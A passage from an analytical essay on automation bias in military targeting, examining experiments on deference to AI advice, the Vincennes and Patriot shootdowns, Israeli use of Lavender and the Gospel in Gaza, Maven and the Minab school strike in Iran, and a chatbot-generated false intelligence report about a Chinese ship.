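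A difference between civilians and soldiers can't be the whole explanation, because civilians also appear to have deferred much less in the aircraft task than in Holbrook's, where they changed their answers about 60 to 67% of the time. Holbrook's figures cover only cases in which the robot disagreed, while the 18.2% for the aircraft task appears to include civilians whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore agreed with the wrong advice. If the civilians' first answers in the easier rounds were right about as often as in practice, they gave in to roughly 35% of the wrong advice that contradicted them. The same calculation gives about 11% for the cadets. Both figures are rough estimates.

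The most likely reason is the difference in what participants could still see. In the aircraft task, a participant who doubted the AI could compare the tail and wings with the list of features. In Holbrook's task, the symbol had disappeared, and participants had only a faint memory of it. The Australian trainees could see the stranger throughout, and the labels had no detectable effect. These results suggest that people resist wrong advice better when they have independent evidence to check it against, although no experiment has varied only the availability of that evidence.

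Abstraction layers in targeting software often remove that evidence. An officer with live video is in a similar position to the Australian gunner, but one who has only a symbol and a label, with no quick way to check how the software produced them, is closer to Holbrook's participants. Military training might still protect that officer, but the experiments with cadets and trainees can't show this because both groups could see what they were judging.

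Dobos and colleagues think that their warning made trainees distrust the labels, but a warning does not always have that effect. People followed Holbrook's robot even though it also said that it could be wrong. A warning may help only when a person has something else to rely on, because knowing that software makes mistakes does not tell an officer whether it has made one now.

Israeli personnel became warier of AI as the expected harm to civilians rose, while Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot in a task framed around the deaths of children. The results may differ because only the Israeli participants had a choice that seemed safe. They could refuse the strike if they doubted the software, and high collateral damage made refusal more attractive. Holbrook and colleagues told participants that sparing an enemy would also kill civilians. High stakes may therefore make people more cautious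 about killing without making them more sceptical of machines in general. If so, an officer might question a recommendation to strike but readily accept one to hold fire, even if holding fire leaves friendly troops in danger.

The timing of the advice probably matters too. Both Kahn's and Holbrook's participants had to give an answer before the adviser gave one. People who have already made a judgement have a reason to defend it, and a disagreement shows them that somebody has made a mistake. Targeting software usually presents its recommendation first. An officer who sees "mobile radar" before looking at the photograph may never form an independent view, so experiments of this kind could understate over-reliance in a headquarters.

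Expertise is the hardest factor to assess, because no study compared experienced targeting officers with beginners. The West Point cadets and Australian trainees had military training and knew more about weapons and rules of engagement than most civilians their age, but presumably few had approved a real strike. The Israeli participants were military personnel, though the published summaries do not give the number who had worked in targeting. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, officers in other services and people later in their careers, who might be more or less prone to over-reliance.

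### What a short experiment leaves out

These studies measured how people first treat an unfamiliar aid, but complacency usually grows with months of trouble-free use. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video, and Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions. None of the studies tested anyone at the end of a long shift or after hundreds of approvals.

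A short experiment cannot easily reproduce this, because good systems seldom fail. Suppose targeting software is wrong 2% of the time. About 82% of people who made ten decisions with it would never receive a wrong recommendation, so researchers who want to study errors within ten decisions have to make them much more frequent. The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and so was Holbrook's robot on average. Participants in those experiments were in a very different position from someone who has used a system for six months and hardly ever seen it fail.

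Command pressure was also missing. No superior was waiting for a list of targets, and the cadets earned a small bonus for finishing the survey whatever they answered. In a headquarters, an officer who rejects many recommendations may have to explain the delay. If a unit's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to the organisation and not to automation bias in the individual. The distinction helps in finding a remedy, but a mistaken strike does the same harm in either case. Press reports of Israeli officers approving targets in about 20 seconds do not necessarily conflict with the Israeli experiments, since a person who is sceptical of AI may still approve quickly under orders.

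Most of these omissions probably make the experiments underestimate over-reliance, because fatigue, haste and a long run of correct advice all discourage checking. Others could make them overestimate it. An officer who has seen software mistake a tractor for a tank may distrust it for years, and one who expects an investigation into every civilian death has more reason to check the video than a student in an experiment does.

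Armies could use their own exercises, in which the organisers know what every target is, to test whether the scepticism that cadets and soldiers bring to a new system survives regular use. Staff could work for several weeks with a system that was nearly always right. The organisers could then insert a few false targets without warning, hide a few real ones from the software, and record which evidence each officer opened before deciding. They could then compare the first week with the last.

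## What went wrong with the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems?

Accident inquiries can examine conditions that short experiments leave out, such as mortal danger. Two American accidents have unusually full public records. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

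The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Like Patriot, it can fire by itself or leave the decision to people. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy favoured its sailors' judgement when using Aegis, while the Army favoured the machine when using Patriot. On this view, the Vincennes crew relied on their system too little and the Patriot crews relied on theirs too much.

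### The seven minutes of Flight 655

In July 1988 the Vincennes was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant ships. An Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, USS Stark, the year before, and captains now had orders not to wait until someone shot at them. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and intelligence staff had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai.

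The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. He had testimony from the ship's crew and magnetic tapes on which Aegis had recorded the airliner's movements second by second.

The ship's radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off. Under local orders, American crews had to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft checked a timetable of airline flights, but this flight had left 27 minutes late.

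About three minutes into the flight, he reported a possible F-14. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code, and his display had shown a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner had not sent that code. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but a separate setting determined the distance from which his display accepted replies, and it did not follow the selected aircraft. He had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal. After his report, another sailor tagged the airliner's track "F-14" on the large screens.

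The officer in charge of the air picture told the American commander in the Gulf that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander agreed but told the crew to warn it first. They sent repeated warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. American crews already knew that airliners did not answer on the military one. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian one either, because he was climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

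One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him with a raised hand. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. At about 15 miles, the sailor who relayed aircraft data began reporting that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds later. The airliner was still climbing when two missiles hit it eight miles from the ship.

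| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with estimates of about 6,000 to 10,000 feet at launch |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | A code that civilian or military aircraft can send | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over three miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

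Officials at first repeated the crew's version, which might have remained the official account without the tapes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving at over 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor.

Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes. During that time one of the ship's two guns jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and loose equipment off the desks. At its recorded speed, the airliner took about a minute and a half to close from 20 miles to 10, and inside 10 miles the ship's missiles were less likely to stop an attacker.

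### Why the crew reported a descent

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis identified it as civilian. Crowe noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The transponder code didn't establish that the aircraft was civilian either, since a military aircraft could send the same kind of code. Even a crew that trusted Aegis completely would have known that the aircraft was climbing but not whether it was civilian.

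Another explanation is that the correct data were hard to use. Rogers worked mainly from large screens, which showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its altitude. Smaller consoles showed altitude as a number, and an operator had to compare successive readings to notice that an aircraft was climbing. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own screen, so he learned the airliner's altitude from what people told him. Crowe tried a mock-up of the displays and thought that captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He suggested adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen.

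Poor displays can't explain the whole mistake. The sailor who reported that the aircraft was descending had the correct altitude on his own console, and so did the officer who passed the report to Rogers. The officer later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them", meaning the men he had worked with. Three others in the control room supported the report, but Crowe couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently.

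Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, why the testimony differed from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts information that doesn't fit. The intelligence warnings, the gunfight and the F-14 label had all led the crew to expect an attack. The airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared may have made a similar mistake. But the specialists already knew about the error when they proposed this explanation, and other causes could have produced it. The aircraft's range was falling, and Fogarty thought the sailor might have confused range with altitude, or read out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes.

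There were also errors of memory. A supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty traced that figure to about half a minute after the missiles struck, when the wreckage was falling.

The airliner's track number provides another explanation. The Vincennes had first numbered the aircraft 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131. The ships' computers merged the two records under the frigate's number, then reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

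Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this doesn't rule out a mistake over 4474, and his own timeline offers some evidence of one. About two minutes before the Vincennes fired, one of its console operators called up 4474 for five seconds. The number then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that crew members remembered for the airliner. But the system dropped that track 40 seconds later, before most of the reports of a descent, so confusion over the number can explain only part of the error. The tapes didn't preserve what Rogers and his senior officers had selected on their consoles, so nobody can check which number Rogers used.

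The record therefore supports part of each of these explanations. An awkward control helped to produce the F-14 label, and the label and the warnings made an attack seem likely. Two men then passed on reports that the aircraft was descending, which they could have disproved by glancing at their consoles. The mix-up over track numbers probably happened but is harder to connect to the decision to fire.

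It is less clear that reading the altitude correctly would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, who headed the U.S. command for the region, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still unidentified, silent and heading for the ship, and could have attacked from its true height. If Crowe was right, the order to assume that unknown aircraft were hostile mattered more than the misreading. All three officers were judging their own side, and Crowe put the main blame on Iran.

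Too much trust in Aegis also deprived the Vincennes of an independent check. David Carlson, captain of the Sides, saw on his own radar that the contact was climbing steadily, and judged it to be an airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that he didn't transmit this because he assumed the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* also describes his view that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

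### Patriot in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's task was to defend against ballistic missiles, not aircraft. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

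On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the operators believed they were the target. The aircraft hadn't answered the battery's electronic query. A British inquiry found the operators had about a minute to decide.

A day later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that he took for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had been mistakenly tracking his aircraft. This time the pilot misidentified the battery, but the error came from the same failure of friendly forces to recognise each other.

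On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot killed as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

Patriot can classify an object by its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification query. Friendly military aircraft answer an encrypted query known as Mode 4. If the equipment at either end fails, Patriot gets no reply from a friendly aircraft, just as it would get none from an enemy missile, and the computer has to depend on how the object is moving. The board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

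Information from other radars could have corrected a wrong label, but the links for sharing it were weak. A controller elsewhere might have followed an aircraft since take-off but been unable to tell the battery. The board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and that even its connection to its own headquarters was sometimes unreliable.

Patriot's designers had also prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which operators would have little time to examine each target, so its procedures were largely automatic. In Iraq, there were only nine missile engagements, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical error rate, it would have produced about four false "missile" labels alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of the labels would have been wrong.

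### Trust, training and a minute to decide

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for the U.S. Army, studied the Patriot incidents and concluded that operators had been in control only in name and had, in effect, handed control to the machine. He described their automation bias as "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" (quoted in Kahn and colleagues).

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, but Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents. In those cases, a human in the loop approved the attack on a friendly aircraft because the label was wrong. Automatic engagement therefore does not explain all of the incidents.

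Training taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them further reason to trust it. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Another researcher whom Kahn and colleagues quote argued that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice if its operators are badly trained.

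Hawley's word "unwarranted" is a fair description of the system, which had known faults, but whether it is fair to the operators depends on what they knew. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for a missile coming towards them, got no reply to their query, and had a minute to decide. A more sceptical crew could have waited a few more seconds and might have seen that it was an aircraft, but if the label had been right, waiting might have killed them. They could weigh those risks only if someone had taught them how often the software raised false alarms and what one looked like.

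This is stronger evidence of overtrust by the Army than by individual operators, because the officers who wrote the procedures had years to consider a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews's summary, the board found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Greater human control would have helped only if the troops also had better information, because an operator who must approve every launch but sees the same wrong symbol is likely to approve the same launch.

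In both cases, the people deciding to fire had no time to verify the information they relied on. The Patriot operators trusted their software's wrong classification and had little with which to check it. Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, trusted his crew and never saw the computer's altitude data, which was correct. More distrust of computers would therefore not have helped Flight 655, and might have made matters worse.

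### What the services changed

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays on Aegis cruisers and psychological testing for their operators. He and Crowe decided against disciplining anyone. To address two documented faults, Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder setting follow the selected aircraft.

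The presumption of hostility lasted longer. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, that warns sailors that identification equipment may be faulty and tells them to gather more information. But it also says they must assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come. On a busy day, that instruction could put another crew in much the same position as the Vincennes crew.

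After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board called for a repair to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defence systems, and software, displays and training that gave operators more control. Pentagon testers later said that properly evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulations with friendly aircraft as well as missiles, a mix closer to what crews had faced in Iraq.

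Some of the larger repairs were slow or never happened as planned. The board expected Patriot to merge by about 2015 into a new system called MEADS, whose radars would cover every direction and share data more widely, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy it. The American military replaced Mode 4 with a newer identification system, Mode 5, but the changeover lasted until about 2020. There is less public evidence on whether crews kept the larger role the board wanted for them. The full report is classified, and a change in training can fade as instructors move on and people forget the accident.

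### Why accidents can't give a rate

These cases show that people can misread correct data and approve wrong classifications, but not how often they do either. To calculate a rate of over-reliance, investigators would need to know how often a system gave wrong advice and how often its operators followed that advice, but an accident inquiry usually starts with a case in which nobody caught the error.

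Suppose one air defence system mislabels 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile in a year, and its crews catch 998 of the errors but shoot down the other two aircraft. Another system mislabels only two, and its crews shoot down both. Newspapers would report two shootdowns in each case, although the first system's crews followed 0.2% of the wrong labels and the second system's crews followed all of them.

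The numbers available from Iraq have the same gap. They don't show how often crews relied too heavily on the system. The loss of two aircraft in 41,000 sorties sounds very low, while the board's summary lists two friendly aircraft among the 11 targets Patriot engaged, which sounds alarmingly high. Most sorties probably never produced a wrong label, and the summary doesn't include the number of wrong labels that crews noticed and ignored. If an operator fired at a real missile without checking anything, the engagement would still count as a success.

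Inquiries rarely examine mistakes that crews correct in time. In the month before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, American ships in and around the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. None led to a shootdown, but some may have involved mistakes that a crew corrected. A challenge can also endanger aircraft even if the ship does not fire. On 8 June, a British airliner landing at Dubai turned as an American warship had instructed and narrowly missed another civilian aircraft.

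Investigators also search more thoroughly after a disaster. If they examined a successful engagement as closely as Fogarty examined this one, they might find people talking over each other, misremembered altitudes and unverified reports too. If such faults are common even when the target is hostile, finding them after an accident doesn't prove that they caused it.

Recordings from exercises and uneventful patrols could provide the missing comparison. The Aegis tapes captured radar data and the button presses of many operators. A navy could take a random sample of such recordings, count the wrong identifications, and see how often someone checked the altitude or the transponder code before accepting them.

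## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show about approving targets at speed?

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that an intelligence officer in the Gaza war had spent about 20 seconds on each person he approved for attack. In February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day. Critics often treat such figures as proof that people no longer really decide what to attack. Israel and the United States keep secret the records that could settle this by showing who checked what before each strike. Most of the public evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials, or from spokesmen with an interest in defending the strikes.

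### Lavender and the Gospel

Abraham wrote two investigations for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The first, in November 2023, described the Gospel, software that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The second described Lavender, which marks people.

The Israeli military disputes much of this reporting, but not the speed it describes. In November 2023 it announced that the Gospel helped staff produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI-assisted system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

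For the Lavender story, Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software compared residents of Gaza with known militants and scored each person from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could changing phones every few months. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said the total kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under a broader definition, the list also included police officers and civil defence workers.

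These officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. The officer who mentioned 20 seconds said he used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he did dozens of these checks a day. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) repeats the magazine's claim that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

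The 90% figure is more informative than a developer's usual accuracy claim because it describes the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged. If staff checked 300 names, chance alone could put the true number of errors anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. But the sample doesn't show how many were wrongly flagged after the army broadened its definition, which would bring in weaker cases. A link to Hamas also doesn't make someone a fighter. And if the checkers used the same phone records as the software, they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

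The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

A talk from before the war makes the first denial hard to accept. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told a conference in Tel Aviv that his team had used machine learning to find Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. He also said that people made the decisions. The denial about independent checks is harder to judge, because an army can require these checks while some units skip them. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work, so it doesn't show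 how long others took.

If he approved 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each, the checks took him 20 minutes in total. Either other duties filled the rest of his shift, or he could have spent longer on each name and saw no reason to. In the second case, the checks would have been short because someone had decided that 20 seconds was enough, not because there were too many targets.

### Orders that accept mistakes

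Suppose two officers approve an attack on the same man, whom the software has wrongly marked as a militant. The first has a file showing that the man is a schoolteacher but doesn't open it, because the software is usually right. The second wants to open the file, but his commander has told him to move on because one wrong name in ten is acceptable. The first officer shows automation bias, while the second may trust the software as much as it deserves and is carrying out a policy that accepts known errors.

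Abraham's sources mostly describe the second situation. One said that there was no "zero-error" policy, and that officers went ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular man because it was right often enough on average. An officer can follow such an order while disliking the software, so these accounts don't contradict the experiment in which Israeli personnel preferred advice from human analysts.

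Commanders can show automation bias too. A general who sees "90%" in a briefing and never asks how staff calculated it has relied too much on automation, even if he never uses the software. Outsiders would need to know what the generals asked about the sample to tell whether they trusted it too much or knowingly accepted its limits.

The rules on harm to bystanders probably mattered more than the error rate. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In 100 attacks on junior militants, a 10% error rate would mean that 10 of the targets were the wrong people, while a limit of 15 would allow up to 1,500 bystander deaths. That figure is a maximum, not an estimate of how many died, and it would be the same if Lavender made no errors.

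Later reporting supports this emphasis. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Before the war the limits had usually been much lower. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said its methods were lawful. The Washington Post reported the same month that the army had reduced the human intelligence required to confirm a prediction from Lavender from two pieces to one when the war began.

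If these accounts are right, an officer with no automation bias could still have approved most of the same strikes, because his orders permitted them. Training him to be more sceptical would then change little. Keating blames over-reliance on AI for some of the civilian deaths in Gaza. That may be true, but nobody has published the evidence needed to distinguish those deaths from the ones the rules allowed.

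### A thousand targets in a day

American officials have spoken more openly about the software they used in Iran. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said AI helped staff work through vast amounts of data quickly while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. The article also cites a Washington Post report from March that the Maven software was generating and ranking targets for the campaign.

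O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that it stored the coordinates and passed on the order, so even a building that analysts had known about for 20 years could count as a Maven-supported target.

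A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. If 20 people shared the targets, each would have 50, or about 29 minutes per target without rest. In general:

time per check = (number of reviewers × hours each one works) ÷ (number of targets × checks per target)

Only the approximate number of targets is public for the first day in Iran, and the answer varies greatly with the other quantities.

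| Assumption for 1,000 targets | Time for each check |
|---|---|
| One approver, working 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 approvers, working 24 hours | About 29 minutes |
| 20 approvers, working 24 hours, with two checking every target | About 14 minutes |
| 20 approvers, working 8 hours each | About 10 minutes |
| 20 approvers, working 8 hours a day for 30 days beforehand | Almost 5 hours |

The last row matters because staff can choose targets for the opening strikes of a war weeks or months before the missiles land, especially when the targets are buildings. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets, but gives no figure. The pace fell after the first day. If 13,000 is the total for 30 days, the remaining days averaged about 410 targets each,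 which would give 20 approvers working around the clock about 70 minutes per target.

A short final approval is also hard to judge without knowing what checks came before it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes, and that the commanders in two headquarters each spend 86 seconds on a target and catch one in five of the mistakes that reach them. In the first headquarters, analysts and lawyers have already caught 45 of the mistakes, so the commander catches one of the remaining five and four get through. In the second, nobody has checked the targets beforehand, and 40 mistakes get through.

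To answer criticism of 20-second approvals, an army would have to show that earlier checks were independent of one another and that people actually carried them out, not just that they existed. If each reviewer assumes that someone else has examined the photograph, adding reviewers will increase the recorded review time without anyone looking at it. In September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported testimony to Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

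### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher, including the figure of at least 175 that Turse (2026) gave in *Pentagon Report* in March. An early Pentagon finding that month attributed the strike to a "targeting error".

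The fullest account of the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation and published its findings in September. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's report, satellite pictures showed walls between the school and the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some of these changes dated back almost a decade. An analyst had noticed and recorded some of them by 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility.

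Speed and staffing apparently made the mistake harder to catch. The officials mentioned the shortened deadline and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Mehr, an Iranian news agency, says the investigation found that Central Command's team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no one on the team had checked the site before the attack. Mehr has an incentive to present American conduct in the worst light, so the numbers need confirmation, but they are consistent with the cuts that other outlets describe. If a proper check took half an hour, one specialist would need about 62 eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, while ten would need just over six.

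Investigators also found over-reliance on AI, according to the officials. Hindustan Times reports that some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Both could be right, because the software may have worked as its makers intended while its users counted on a check that it didn't perform. If so, this was an unusual omission error. In the cockpit experiments, the aid was supposed to announce certain events and sometimes failed to. At Minab, staff may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, when the system wasn't built to give one. More experience with Maven wouldn't necessarily have corrected this assumption, because staff would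 have seen no warning whether the data were good or bad.

No official has confirmed that the software nominated the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but other summaries of Bloomberg's reporting don't include this. The New Indian Express concludes only that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. These statements are compatible, since a program can recommend a target that a person then approves. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he had no part in this war.

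Whether Maven nominated the school may matter less than it seems. If the main database listed the site as a military facility, a planner working from a spreadsheet could also have chosen it as a target. Correcting that entry would probably have saved the school even with Maven in use, but removing Maven without correcting the entry might not have. Even if Maven did not choose the school, it could have contributed by making it possible to attack so many sites at once, or by giving tired staff the impression that the data had already been checked.

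Extra time would not have helped either if the approver had spent it rereading the same database entry, which listed the site as military, but even a minute with a recent photograph might have shown a playground.

The military has since changed its procedures. The Russian site 72news, relaying Bloomberg through the RIA Novosti agency, reports dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data for tracking where civilians are, and AI checks on what a building is used for. Palantir's new tools recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it. These changes suggest that the old process lacked such checks, but they don't prove that AI caused the strike, because a company may add a feature that would have caught someone else's error. Some officials privately warned that a repeat was still likely.

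The official findings remain unpublished. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing, but others told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. In late November, 72news, citing The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not given a cause. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. That finding isn't binding, and it doesn't address the software's part in the attack.

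Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people using them might be unable to keep up. Their claim is more modest than the article's title suggests. It also leaves out the database, which was wrong years before users had to keep up with the systems.

### The Chinese ship

In the other American case, an analyst used a chatbot, and there is no targeting software in the published account. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. Its four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called the operation off.

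Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the most detailed account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated the report.

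Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst but not certain, because nobody has reported what he or she checked, or whether any evidence against the chatbot's answer was available. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions.

As far as the published accounts show, the officers who received the report didn't know that a machine had drawn its conclusion. They trusted a document that looked like a colleague's work, so automation bias is a poor description of what happened to them. Even a commander trained to distrust AI would have had no reason to apply that training. The second use of AI may therefore have done as much harm as the first, because it removed the main sign that the claim needed checking.

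Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford scholar and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't pass on how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data come from. Before chatbots, an analyst could have made a similar mistake by misreading a chemical name and typing up a confident report. But even a careless analyst might have noticed a gap while writing the report, and one who gets a finished document from a chatbot has less chance to notice it.

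One source's claim that the episode "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have responded, and boarding a ship doesn't always lead to war. A person caught the error, and had time to do so because a boarding takes a while to organise. CNN's account doesn't explain what made officials look again, so it is unclear whether a required check worked or somebody happened to ask the right question. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that different parts of the government use different AI systems, and that officials knew of no single standard for checking their output.

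### When every target is lawful

These cases all involve mistakes, but Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that software could make wars more destructive even if it made none. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, forbids some attacks and permits others. It doesn't require an army to carry out every attack it permits. Armies have held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find or reach every target. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. An army using such a system could come much closer to attacking every target the law allows.

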